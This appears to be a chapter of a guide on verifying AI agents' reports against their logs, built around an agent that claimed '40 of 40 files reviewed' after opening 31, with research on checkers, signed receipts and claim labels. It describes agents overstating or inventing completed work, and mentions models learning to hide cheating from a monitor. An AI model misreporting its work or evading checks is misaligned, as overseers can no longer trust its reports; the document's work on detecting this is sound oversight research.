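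Even the right kind of record, such as a successful build or a passing test, can fail to show that a task is complete. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study had to add a dropdown menu to a web page. It updated a form, built the code successfully and reported "All changes are in place", but the page also had separate controls that still used text boxes. Another agent had to make sure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all got the same indexes. Its two tests passed, but the code skipped the indexes if a table already had a certain kind of key, and neither test covered that case.

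For the 40-file review, the object is the folder that will go into the release, not a similar one for a test system. The version is wrong if a colleague edited a file after the agent opened it. The conditions include how much of each file the tool returned, since some tools return only the beginning of a long file.

Step 5 is there to catch omissions. Suppose the engineer had also asked the agent to look for passwords stored in the files. The table has no row for passwords, so checking every row would not reveal that the agent never looked. An agent can also leave out a choice it made along the way, such as dropping incomplete records from an analysis, an example from Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*

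The engineer can then accept the three faults and send the rest back. The message should list the nine unopened files and give a rule for what counts as "critical". The next log will show whether the agent opened those files.

### The acceptance questions

Yang and colleagues turned their four categories of false claim into questions to ask before accepting an agent's work. The table below paraphrases the questions and applies them to the review.

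| Question | What the engineer inspects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which required results has the agent established, and under what conditions? | The 40 names in the folder listing and the names of the files opened | The agent opened 31. Nine remain. |
| What action, number or verdict does the log show? | The text of the three faults and any rule for "critical" | The faults are real. No rule exists, so "none critical" is unsupported. |
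| Does the evidence come from the right source, object and version? | The folder's location and each file's edit history | The log identifies the folder. Only the edit history can show whether a file changed later. |
| What supports a stated cause or technical rule? | Code, documentation, or a test that separates possible causes | The table offers no explanation, so there is nothing to check. |

The last question would matter if the agent had written that one of the faults caused last week's outage. Finding the faulty setting in the file would not be enough to show that it caused the outage. The questions come from an analysis of past mistakes, and Yang and colleagues have not tested whether reviewers who use them catch more mistakes.

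### Checking a sample

The engineer could pick a few files at random and look for each one in the log. If N is the number of files, K the number unopened and n the number picked, the chance of finding at least one unopened file is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five picks, the chance that all five turn out to be opened files is 31/40 × 30/39 × 29/38 × 28/37 × 27/36, or about 26%. The chance of finding at least one unopened file is therefore 74%. With ten picks it is 95%.

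Those figures depend on how many files the agent skipped, which the engineer doesn't know in advance:

| Unopened files, out of 40 | Chance of finding one with 5 picks | With 10 picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 34% | 59% |
| 9 | 74% | 95% |
| 20 | 98% | over 99.9% |

If the agent opened all ten of the files picked, it is unlikely to have skipped nine files. But an agent that skipped three would pass this test 41% of the time, and one of the three could contain the worst fault. The picks also have to be random, because if the agent worked through the folder in order and stopped after 31 files, checking the first ten would not reveal the skipped files.

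For this log, a full count takes less work than a sample. Every file-opening request includes the file's name, so the engineer can list the names, remove duplicates, and compare them with the folder listing. This should take a few minutes at most, and it identifies all nine missing files.

Sampling is more useful when each check takes a long time. Someone has to reread the 31 opened files to find out whether the agent judged them correctly. At ten minutes each, all 31 would take more than five hours, while five would take 50 minutes. The same formula applies, with N as 31 and K as the number of files the agent misjudged. Rare mistakes are still hard to find by sampling. In a very large collection where one item in a hundred is wrong, a reader needs about 300 random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong item.

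### What the report alone can't show

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied programming sessions to measure how much of an agent's work its report mentions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

They also gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, editing or running commands. They scored each list against the log, with 1 for a perfect match and deductions for missing or extra actions. The average score was 0.20, so the model could not reliably tell from the report alone what types of action the agent had taken.

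A summary is meant to leave things out, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. Their measures also give short reports low scores even when they are accurate. They matched each claim to at most one action, so the accurate sentence "31 of 40 files reviewed" would count as mentioning only one of the engineer's 32 tool calls. A correct list of four actions would score only about 0.13 against a log of 59 actions.

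A report's brevity is also a weak warning sign. The share of unmentioned actions was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The engineer doesn't need a sentence about each of the 31 opened files, but does need to know about the other nine.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards the agent's original plan. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports all three steps. The whole report matches the plan, but only two thirds of it matches the log. The score is the first share minus the second, which here is one third. A score above zero means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

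The median score across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But scores rose as the work departed from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this rise follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that fits the plan also fits the log, so the score can't be above zero. The definitions don't force scores above zero when an agent abandons its plan, yet reports from the sessions that departed furthest from the plan did tend to be closer to the plan than to the log.

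"40 of 40" could be an example of such drift if the agent planned to open 40 files and reported the plan instead of what it did. A reader who compared the report with the plan would find that they agreed.

### How people check in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some review the agent's plan carefully, then assume that the agent followed it. Others treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct, or skim summaries and spot-check whatever looks odd.

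Developers also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Interviews can't show how often each shortcut misses a mistake. Twelve of the developers also worked at the same company as the researchers, and most of the tasks they gave agents were small.

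People also tend to pay less attention as a job goes on. In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), a small formative study, engineers read closely while planning but engaged less later. They did the easiest checks first and looked deeper only if those failed.

A visible failure may restore attention for a short time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the evidence is weak, but it is another reason to check routinely instead of only after an obvious failure.

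Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked enough. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden defect. The time they spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself.

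Software can make checking easier without making it much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge a web-browsing agent's answers. Half the time, participants saw the agent's steps and screenshots. The rest of the time, they also saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps.

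With the checklist, participants identified wrong answers faster, but their overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few people. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. The checklist showed a green tick for any requirement the agent reported meeting, even if the report was false. In an earlier study by the same team, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

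The kind of help people get when checking a report also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check facts that a model had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 70% of the answers were right. Each participant saw either the full article, three relevant passages from it, or another model's explanation of the answer.

| What participants saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
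|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but these averages imply that participants rejected about 74% of wrong answers with the full article, 81% with the passages, and only 40% with the explanation. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm.

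The engineer would therefore do better to ask the agent where each fault is and then read those lines in the file than to ask it why the review is sound. Reading passages is less suitable for checking a claim such as "none critical", which covers everything in the files. Irons and colleagues found somewhat higher accuracy with the full text than with passages for answers that drew on more of the article, though this difference could be due to chance.

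### How much to check

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiment spent nearly four minutes on each answer. At that rate, a report with six claims would take about 24 minutes to check, and someone who received 20 such reports a day would spend about eight hours checking them. Rework adds to that time. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that whenever an agent fixes a problem, they have to review the code again in case it changed something else.

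When people are asked to approve every action, they can end up checking none of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems, including 80 in which actions were approved automatically. Some users choose automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

A check is worth doing if p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the claim is false, d the chance that the check would expose a false claim, L the loss from acting on one, and c the effort of checking. For example, if one claim in ten is false and a four-minute check exposes three quarters of the false ones, the check is worth doing when a mistake would lose you more than about 53 minutes. Rough guesses at these numbers are often enough, because the possible losses vary so widely, from a minute's annoyance to a failed release.

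If the 40 files belong to a prototype that will be deleted next week, the engineer can reasonably accept the table after a glance. For an ordinary release that is easy to reverse, it makes sense to count the files the agent opened and read the three faults. If the files control payments, the engineer should also reread a random sample of the files the agent passed as clean. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests having a second person review consequential actions, and grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together. For the payments release, a colleague could reread a different sample before seeing the agent's table.

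## Checking claims automatically against the log

The engineer can count the opened files by hand in a few minutes, but someone who receives 20 reports a day can't check them all this way. Software can do part of the work. Most automatic checkers extract the claims from a report, find the log entries that bear on each one, compare the two, and return a verdict with the evidence. For the engineer's table, the steps would go like this:

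| Step | What the checker does | What this exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the claims | Splits "40 of 40 files reviewed" into "the folder holds 40 files" and "the agent reviewed all of them", and lists the other entries | The 94% isn't attached to any particular claim |
| Find log entries | Finds the folder listing, 31 file-opening calls and the three faulty settings | The log has no source for the 94% and no rule for "critical" |
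| Compare | Removes the 31 opened names from the 40 listed names | The agent never opened nine files |
| Return a verdict | Marks the review of all 40 files "contradicted" and names the nine, and marks "none critical" and the 94% "could not check" | The engineer can see which claims still lack evidence |

The "could not check" verdict matters because a checker that returns only "pass" or "fail" has to count missing evidence as one or the other. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes software for running agents in which the checking program signals a failure whenever it can't complete a check, so that missing evidence doesn't count as a pass.

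These steps start from the report, so they can't catch omissions, such as a password search that the engineer requested but that is missing from the table. To catch those, the checker would also need to go through the original request.

### What a fixed rule can settle

A fixed rule is enough to check a claim when the claim and the log entry both have a definite form. Such a rule can show whether the agent opened a named file, how many different files it opened, and whether a command returned an error. It can't show whether a passing test covers what the user asked for, or whether a faulty setting is serious.

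In their study of how much agents' reports leave out, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked claims with rules first. When a claim named a file or command, their software looked for the first log entry that contained the name. It accepted a denial, such as "I did not modify the config", if no entry involved that file. Rules produced 45.2% of the verdicts, and a language model produced nearly all the rest.

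Matching names alone is a weak test. If an agent only read a file but claims to have edited it, the claim would pass unless the rule also compares the type of action.

### Signed tool receipts

A rule is only as good as the log it reads. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a way to stop a model from inventing log entries. The software that runs the agent carries out each tool call and then writes a receipt, which contains:

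- an identifier, the tool's name, and the time and duration of the call
- a hash of the input and a hash of the output (a hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the code)
- the number of results, and facts that the software copied from the output, such as an email's sender
- a signature

The software calculates the signature from some of these fields and a secret key:

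signature = HMAC(key, identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)

HMAC is a standard function that nobody can feasibly compute without the key, and the model never sees the key. A model can write that it opened file 37 and even make up a receipt identifier, but it can't produce a valid receipt.

The signature formula doesn't directly cover the number of results or the copied facts, although Basu writes that changing the number would invalidate the signature. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change a count of 3 to 5 and leave the signature valid. The checker would detect this only if it recounted the results from the original output. Including those fields in the formula would fix this.

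After a tool call, the model receives the output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its answer and tags each claim with its kind of support and the receipt it relies on. The checker then looks up the receipt, verifies the signature, and compares the claim with the recorded number and facts. This adds less than 15 milliseconds per response.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated responses in four languages. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained an inserted error, with 200 of each type:

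| Inserted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claim that a tool found nothing when it returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| Citation of a web page the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The system raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types were equally common and their rates in the table average about 87%.

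The larger problem is that Basu planted the errors, and most are types that a receipt easily exposes. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler. In Yang and colleagues' sample from real sessions, more than two thirds of the false claims overstated what genuine work had achieved. For example, the agent that tested a plug-in with a mock client would have had a valid receipt for a successful test, but that receipt couldn't show that the plug-in would start in the real program.

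Receipts could even appear to support the engineer's table. The folder listing returned 40 names, so its receipt would record 40 results. If the agent cited that receipt for "40 of 40 files reviewed", a check that only compared the numbers would accept the claim. To catch the overclaim, the checker has to match "reviewed" to file-opening calls and count the different files across those 31 receipts.

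A valid signature also doesn't show that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the software doesn't log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account.

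A log with its last entries cut off can still look intact. The checking program in *Bounded Loops* therefore tests separately whether the log is consistent, whether it matches a hash stored elsewhere, and whether it has as many entries as an independent record predicts. An incomplete log could also make an honest agent's true "40 of 40" look like an overclaim, for example if nine file-opening calls were missing.

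### Tracing each number to its source

The 40 in the folder listing is correct, but the agent could use it to describe the wrong thing. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in financial research. They gave three agents 540 questions about documents that companies and investment managers had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

For each number in an answer, the software records exactly where in the document it came from. If the agent calculated the number, the software records the formula and the source of every input, so it can repeat the calculation. It also records what the number is supposed to describe: whose figure it is, what it measures, the period, the unit, and whether it covers one firm or a whole group.

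Each number then gets three verdicts. The value check tests whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. The binding check tests whether the agent's description of the number is correct. The support check tests whether the cited document is authoritative and supports both the number and the description.

When asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in a filing, so it passed the value check, and a checker that only searched the source for it would have accepted the answer. But 256 was one firm's holding, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

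| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers that passed the value check | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Numbers that passed it but failed the binding check | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |

Numbers of the second kind made up 68% to 82% of the numbers that failed any check. This is partly because the definition includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, the range is 54% to 72%. The agents did worst on questions about a group's combined holdings, which covered only nine groups. On these questions, about 91% of the numbers passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check.

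The checker made mistakes too. When the researchers fixed 18 kinds of fault in it, the share of Claude's numbers that passed the binding check rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers hadn't changed. A financial analyst then reviewed a sample of the final verdicts. From that review, the researchers estimated that about 20% of the numbers that failed the binding check were correct and about 5% of those that passed were wrong.

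NumTrace is a benchmark that relies on reference answers the researchers prepared in advance, so it can't check a new report on a new subject. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a future system could hold back any number whose meaning it can't establish from the filings and their rules.

The engineer's case is easier because the rule is simple enough to write beforehand. Each different file opened counts as one file reviewed, so the log gives a total of 31.

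### Judging whether the evidence is enough

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to check claims of every kind, including those that no rule can settle. It uses GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the team's four categories of false claim. The model reads the whole report and the log up to that point, lists the claims it can check, and judges each one faithful or unfaithful, giving its evidence and reasons.

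For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and logs and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods against their own annotations of 2,356 claims from 409 real reports. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that a method flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

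| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |

This is better evidence than a test with inserted errors, because the agents made these false claims during real work. But it doesn't show that the four categories caused the improvement. The plain request didn't ask for a verdict on every claim, which may have made it easier for the model to skip some.

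In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught the false claim and the plain request didn't.

FaithDetector was too strict about another report, in which an agent wrote that installing a project's packages had generated a particular file. The file had been absent before, the installation succeeded, and installing the packages normally creates that file. The annotators accepted the inference, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

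Precision also depends on how common unfaithful claims are. In this test, about one claim in five was unfaithful. If only one in 20 were, and FaithDetector still caught unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged faithful ones at the same rates, about a third of its flags would be wrong.

A checker can also limit what the judging model is given. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that starts from a list of the task's requirements. An investigating model searches the log and the files the agent left behind, and submits each finding with its location. Other software retrieves the content at that location. If the finding is an exact value, the software compares it directly with the retrieved content. If the finding needs interpretation, a separate model call receives only the finding and the retrieved passage, so the investigator's reasoning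 can't affect the judgment. The checker rejects any finding whose source it can't retrieve.

In their example, a user asks for an updated spending report and the agent replies that it has done so. The saved report totals Amazon purchases at $1,147, while the account data in the log gives $1,832.48. A checker has to read both to notice the mismatch. This design starts from a list of requirements, so it could also catch the missing password search if someone had put the search on the list.

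Sanayei and colleagues tested the checker on 637 pairs of agent runs, each pair having one run with an inserted fault and one without. It detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. The best of the other checkers detected 84% and raised false alarms on 13%, even though it had the full log.

The log mattered a great deal in a separate test, where removing it lowered the checker's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, by 0.15. Removing the separate model call lowered F1 by 0.03. Replacing the direct comparisons with a model made almost no difference, so fixed rules may add little accuracy when the model is strong. However, exact claims were rare in that test, and rules still have the advantage of giving the same answer every time.

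Other designs make the evidence easier for a person to inspect. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds a graph that links each claim to the actions, files and tests behind it. In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a route-finding function to a code library, later repaired how it handled missing points, and reported a single passing test run. The graph showed which test covered the original function and which covered the repair. A fixed program copies the log entries into the graph, but a model decides how to group and connect them, so the connections can be wrong. Kim and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

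In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose storing each claim as a separate record that points to the exact value it relies on. If an agent claims that a method improved accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, a simple program can follow the pointer to the results table and compare the figures. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), existing systems often record tool calls but do little to connect them to individual claims.

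### How far to rely on a model judge

A weak judge model can approve most of the false claims it is given. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to judge the claims that their rules couldn't classify. To test it, they hand-coded 99 of those claims without seeing the model's verdicts.

| | Model accepted the claim | Model rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand coding found support in the log | 29 | 7 |
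| Hand coding found no support | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims, or 59%. The researchers decided not to draw conclusions from its verdicts. Rules had already removed the easier claims, and the researchers had picked the 99 claims to cover each type of verdict, so the 59% isn't an error rate for agents' claims in general.

FaithDetector missed only 13% of unfaithful claims. It used a much stronger model and more detailed instructions, but it also judged different claims, so the two results don't show which of these differences mattered most.

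Anyone who plans to use a model judge should first test it on claims from their own work that a person has already checked, and measure its accuracy on the false ones separately. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because a judge that accepted every claim in the FaithDetector test would have been right 79% of the time without catching any false claims.

Model judges can also favor text they generated, according to earlier research that Sanayei and colleagues cite. This bias may be weaker in a checker, because comparing a claim with a log is different from grading text.

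Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from the same family as the models in most of the sessions it judged, which could explain some of its leniency. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich planned a comparison with a model from another family but didn't run it. This bias was less likely in FaithDetector, which used an OpenAI model to judge a collection that came mostly from Claude. Using another company's model as the judge is an easy precaution, though both models may still miss the same mistakes.

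A judge's errors matter more if developers use its verdicts in training. FaithDetector missed 63 of the 484 unfaithful claims. If training penalized only the claims it flagged, the kinds of unfaithful claims it misses could become more common. An agent might learn to write "I completed the configuration review", which is harder to disprove with a count than "40 of 40 files reviewed".

Yang and colleagues warn of this risk but haven't tested it with FaithDetector. Sanayei and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide evidence of cheating. Developers could keep a second checker out of training and use it alongside hand-checked reports to see whether false claims have really become rarer.

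An agent can't change a count of opened files by rewording its report, which makes a fixed rule harder to fool than a model judge. But if training rewarded that count, an agent could still learn to open all 40 files and read one line of each.

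## Defining and assigning labels for verified, inferred and uncertain claims

An automatic checker can show the engineer which of an agent's claims the log supports. Labeling each claim in the report with this information would make it available to every reader. People have marked the basis of their statements for centuries, and the older schemes help show what such a label should record.

### Older schemes

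Some languages mark the basis of a statement in their grammar. In Turkish, someone who saw Ahmet arrive says "Ahmet geldi", while someone who only learned of it afterwards says "Ahmet gelmiş". Linguists call these markers evidentials. Ferdinand de Haan, in *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, found them in 237 of 418 languages. Some languages also separate inference from hearsay. Khalkha Mongolian has a word for inference, as in "he must have come", and Lezgian has a verb ending for hearsay, as in "they say there will be a meeting". De Haan defines evidentials as expressing only what evidence a speaker has, not how confident the speaker is, which languages have other ways to express.

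Classical Indian philosophers made a similar distinction in their theories of knowledge. The Nyāya school recognized four sources of knowledge: perception, inference, analogy and testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* (2011), the fourth-century writer Vātsyāyana held that people can identify the source when they need to, as in "My knowledge is inferential". Philosophers also debated whether failing to perceive something is a separate source of knowledge, as when someone learns that a man isn't at home by not seeing him there. They agreed that a lucky guess is not knowledge.

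NATO intelligence officers give each item of information two grades. The SANS Institute, which trains security analysts, explains that a letter from A (completely reliable) to F (cannot be judged) rates the source, and a number rates the information. According to a copy of the rules that Valentina Dragos posted, officers must decide the two grades independently, so a usually reliable source can still supply an improbable item. A 5 means that the item contradicts earlier information or conflicts sharply with the target's usual behavior. A 6 means that nobody can judge whether the item is true because there is nothing to compare it with, so a 6 is not a worse grade than a 5.

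In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent describes a CIA briefing about aerial photographs. The officer reported a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, then added that it was "almost certainly" military and that its owners might possibly expand it. The photographs showed the runway, but the other two statements were judgments of different strength. Kent wanted analysts to use a few such phrases consistently, with agreed odds. David Wark's survey, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement on other expressions.

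Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI), gives them a standard scale in which "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. The directive requires analysts to distinguish the information they collected from their assumptions and their judgments. A likelihood, such as "very likely", describes the event, and a confidence level, such as "high confidence", describes the basis for the judgment. The directive forbids analysts to combine the two in the same sentence.

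### How a claim is known and how likely it is

Evidentials and the Nyāya sources describe how someone knows a claim, while Kent's phrases describe how likely it is to be true, and the engineer needs to know both.

Suppose past reviews at the company found a critical fault in one configuration file in 100. If faults occur independently, the chance that the nine unopened files contain none is 0.99⁹, or about 91%. On the ODNI scale that is "very likely", although the agent has no evidence about these particular files. Now suppose the agent tested one of the files it did open, the file passed, and 91% of files that pass this test are sound. Both claims are 91% likely, but the engineer should respond to them differently. Opening the nine files would replace a general statistic with evidence about those files. For the tested file, a better test would be more useful than opening it again, which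 might add little.

Knowing only a claim's source isn't enough either, because some inferences are much more certain than others. When an agent infers from a successful copy command that the copy exists, the claim is nearly certain. If it finds a faulty setting and infers that this caused last week's outage, the claim may be little more than a guess.

The labels "verified", "inferred" and "uncertain" record how well the log supports a claim. "Uncertain" is slightly misleading because it sounds like a low probability. If the agent has a basis for estimating how likely the claim is to be true, it can do so in a separate sentence.

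### Two schemes for agents

Two recent proposals for labeling agents' claims borrow from Nyāya. Basu, whose signed receipts record tool calls, sorts claims into six categories. In *Pramāṇa*, titled after the Sanskrit term for a source of knowledge, Kadaboina (2026) proposes a standard record with four types of claim, so that an outside auditor can check the work of agents from different companies.

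| Kind of claim | What Basu's system checks | What Kadaboina's protocol checks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct result | The claim matches the receipt for the tool call | The reported value matches the stored record |
| Inference | The premises appear in the tool's output | The conclusion follows when someone reapplies the named rule to the premises |
| Comparison | The comparison is valid | A fresh calculation gives the stated similarity to the reference case |
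| Outside source | The agent fetched the source | The source contains the quoted passage |
| Nothing found | The tool returned no results | No separate type |
| No evidence | Nothing to check, so the system flags the claim | No separate type |

In one of Basu's examples, an agent reports that Alice sent three emails and that she seems worried about the deadline. The number comes directly from a tool, while the worry is an inference. A checker with only the labels "verified" and "unverified" would have to present the inference as fact or reject it, even though it may be reasonable. But Basu's check on inferences is weak, because it confirms only that there are emails from Alice, not that they show any worry.

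Kadaboina requires more from an inference. In an insurance example, an agent decides that an applicant qualifies for a certain price. It records the applicant's debts, credit score and claims history as measurements, which a checker can compare with the insurer's records. It records the decision as an inference, with its premises and the name of the pricing rule, and cites the policy document that contains the rule. Each check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". The checks don't show whether the pricing rule is fair, which Kadaboina leaves to regulators.

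By this standard, the engineer's agent could not support "none critical", because it has no rule to name. The protocol has gaps too. If the record for a comparison doesn't include a similarity score, the claim passes as long as the software can calculate any score at all. A language model that checks the same inference twice may reach different conclusions. Kadaboina has tested the protocol's record-keeping rules, but has not tested the protocol in the regulated industries it was designed for.

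### A rule for the three labels

For everyday reports, the following rule is simpler. Apply it to each claim on which a decision depends:

1. State the claim with its object, version and conditions.
2. If the log contradicts the claim, correct it or delete it.
3. If an observation in the log settles the claim exactly as stated, label it "verified". Name the check, its object and its time.
4. If the claim follows from logged observations by a step you can write down, label it "inferred". Give the observations and the step.
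5. Otherwise, label it "uncertain" and state what is missing.

Step 2 keeps false claims from being labeled "uncertain". For example, the log shows that "40 of 40 files reviewed" is false. But if a test passed once and failed once on the same code, the observations conflict, and the claim that the code works is uncertain.

Step 3 requires details because "verified" alone gives the reader nothing to look up. "Verified: 31 file-opening calls, release folder, 14:03 to 14:06" points the engineer to specific entries. The time matters because files change. For each cited source, Kadaboina's protocol also stores a hash, a short code that changes whenever the data does. If the source no longer matches its hash, the checker must reject the citation.

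Step 4 requires the most judgment, because almost any claim follows from the log if you assume enough. ODNI tells analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on and to explain what would change if it proved wrong. An agent can do the same. Ordinary assumptions are acceptable, for example that a file was copied if the copy command reported success. A claim should be labeled "uncertain" if it depends on an unchecked assumption about this particular job or is inferred from another uncertain claim.

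### Hard cases

In each of these cases, the agent can verify a narrow claim but may be tempted to report a broader one:

| What the agent has | What it can label "verified" | The broader claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed before its last edit | "All tests passed on the version from 14:02." | "The current version passes all tests." Uncertain, or inferred if the edit couldn't affect the tests. |
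| A plug-in test with a stand-in for the real program | "The plug-in started with the stand-in." | "The plug-in starts in the real program." Uncertain. |
| A search with no matches | "A search of the 31 opened files for 'password' found no matches." | "The 40 files contain no passwords." Uncertain. |
| A subagent's report | "The subagent reported no faults in the nine files." | "The nine files have no faults." Uncertain unless other evidence supports it. |
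| A fact from training | Nothing | "The database uses port 5432 by default." Uncertain until the agent looks it up. |

Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, propose a standard record for AI answers that includes the label "outdated" for old evidence. A three-label scheme doesn't need this label if each "verified" claim records when it was checked, because the result remains true of the version checked at that time.

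A test with a stand-in supports a claim about the real program only if the two behave alike in the relevant way. In the plug-in case that Yang and colleagues describe, the stand-in behaved differently from the real program, and the plug-in hung. If the agent had compared how the two programs start and found no difference, it could have labeled the claim about the real program "inferred" and cited that comparison.

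**Nothing found.** A search can return no matches because there is nothing to find, or because the agent searched the wrong folder or used the wrong word. For example, a search for "password" would miss a password stored under the name "secret". Basu's system checks only that the tool returned no results. The agent can do better by first running the same search on a file it knows contains a match.

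The agent should also state where it searched. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) tested agents that judge scientific claims. Its definitions let an agent reject a claim if a thorough search finds no support, but only "given the scope of the retrieved corpus".

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) sets rules for what an agent with a long-term memory may claim about itself and its user. A message from another party, such as a subagent, can support a claim about what that party reported, but it never counts as the agent's own observation, even after the agent stores or retrieves it. Two records that go back to the same source don't count as independent support. If two subagents relied on the same outdated document, their agreement adds little.

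He and Yu tested their rules on 24 cases. A simpler rule based on source tags let through 18 of the 19 claims it should have stopped, while the full rules let through none and kept all five supported claims. The cases illustrate how a claim can have a source and still lack support, but because He and Yu wrote both the cases and the rules, the results don't show how well the rules would work with real agents.

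Port 5432 is the default for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and a model has probably learned this in training, but He and Yu would still treat it only as a hypothesis. In Basu's test, 71.2% of claims with no evidence were correct, compared with 23.4% of those the system rated "unreliable". NATO's grades of 6 and 5 make much the same distinction. "Uncertain" here means that the log doesn't support the claim, not that the reader should disbelieve it. Labeling every piece of common knowledge this way would be tedious, which is one reason to label only the claims that matter to a decision.

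### The 40-file report with labels

With labels and some invented details, the agent's report might read:

| Claim | Label and basis |
|---|---|
| The release folder holds 40 files. | **Verified:** folder listing, 14:02. |
| I opened 31 of them, but not the nine listed below. | **Verified:** 31 file-opening calls to different files, 14:03 to 14:06. |
| Files 4, 17 and 26 contain the three settings listed below. | **Verified:** text of these files, opened between 14:03 and 14:05. |
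| The three settings are faulty. | **Inferred:** each value is outside the range given in a comment in the same file. |
| The folder contains no other faults. | **Uncertain:** I didn't open nine files and read the other 31 only once. |
| None of the three faults is critical. | **Uncertain:** I have no rule for what counts as critical. |

This is longer than the original table, but it shows the engineer that the next steps are to open the nine files and decide what counts as critical. The agent can still give an opinion about the faults. ODNI warns analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The agent could add, for example, "I don't expect any of the three to stop a service, but I haven't tested this."

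The "94%" is omitted because no one measured it. Ozturk and Aydiner require software to record a missing measurement as missing, with a reason, and never to replace it with zero or a default score. If the company's format has a confidence field, the agent should leave it blank and add "not measured".

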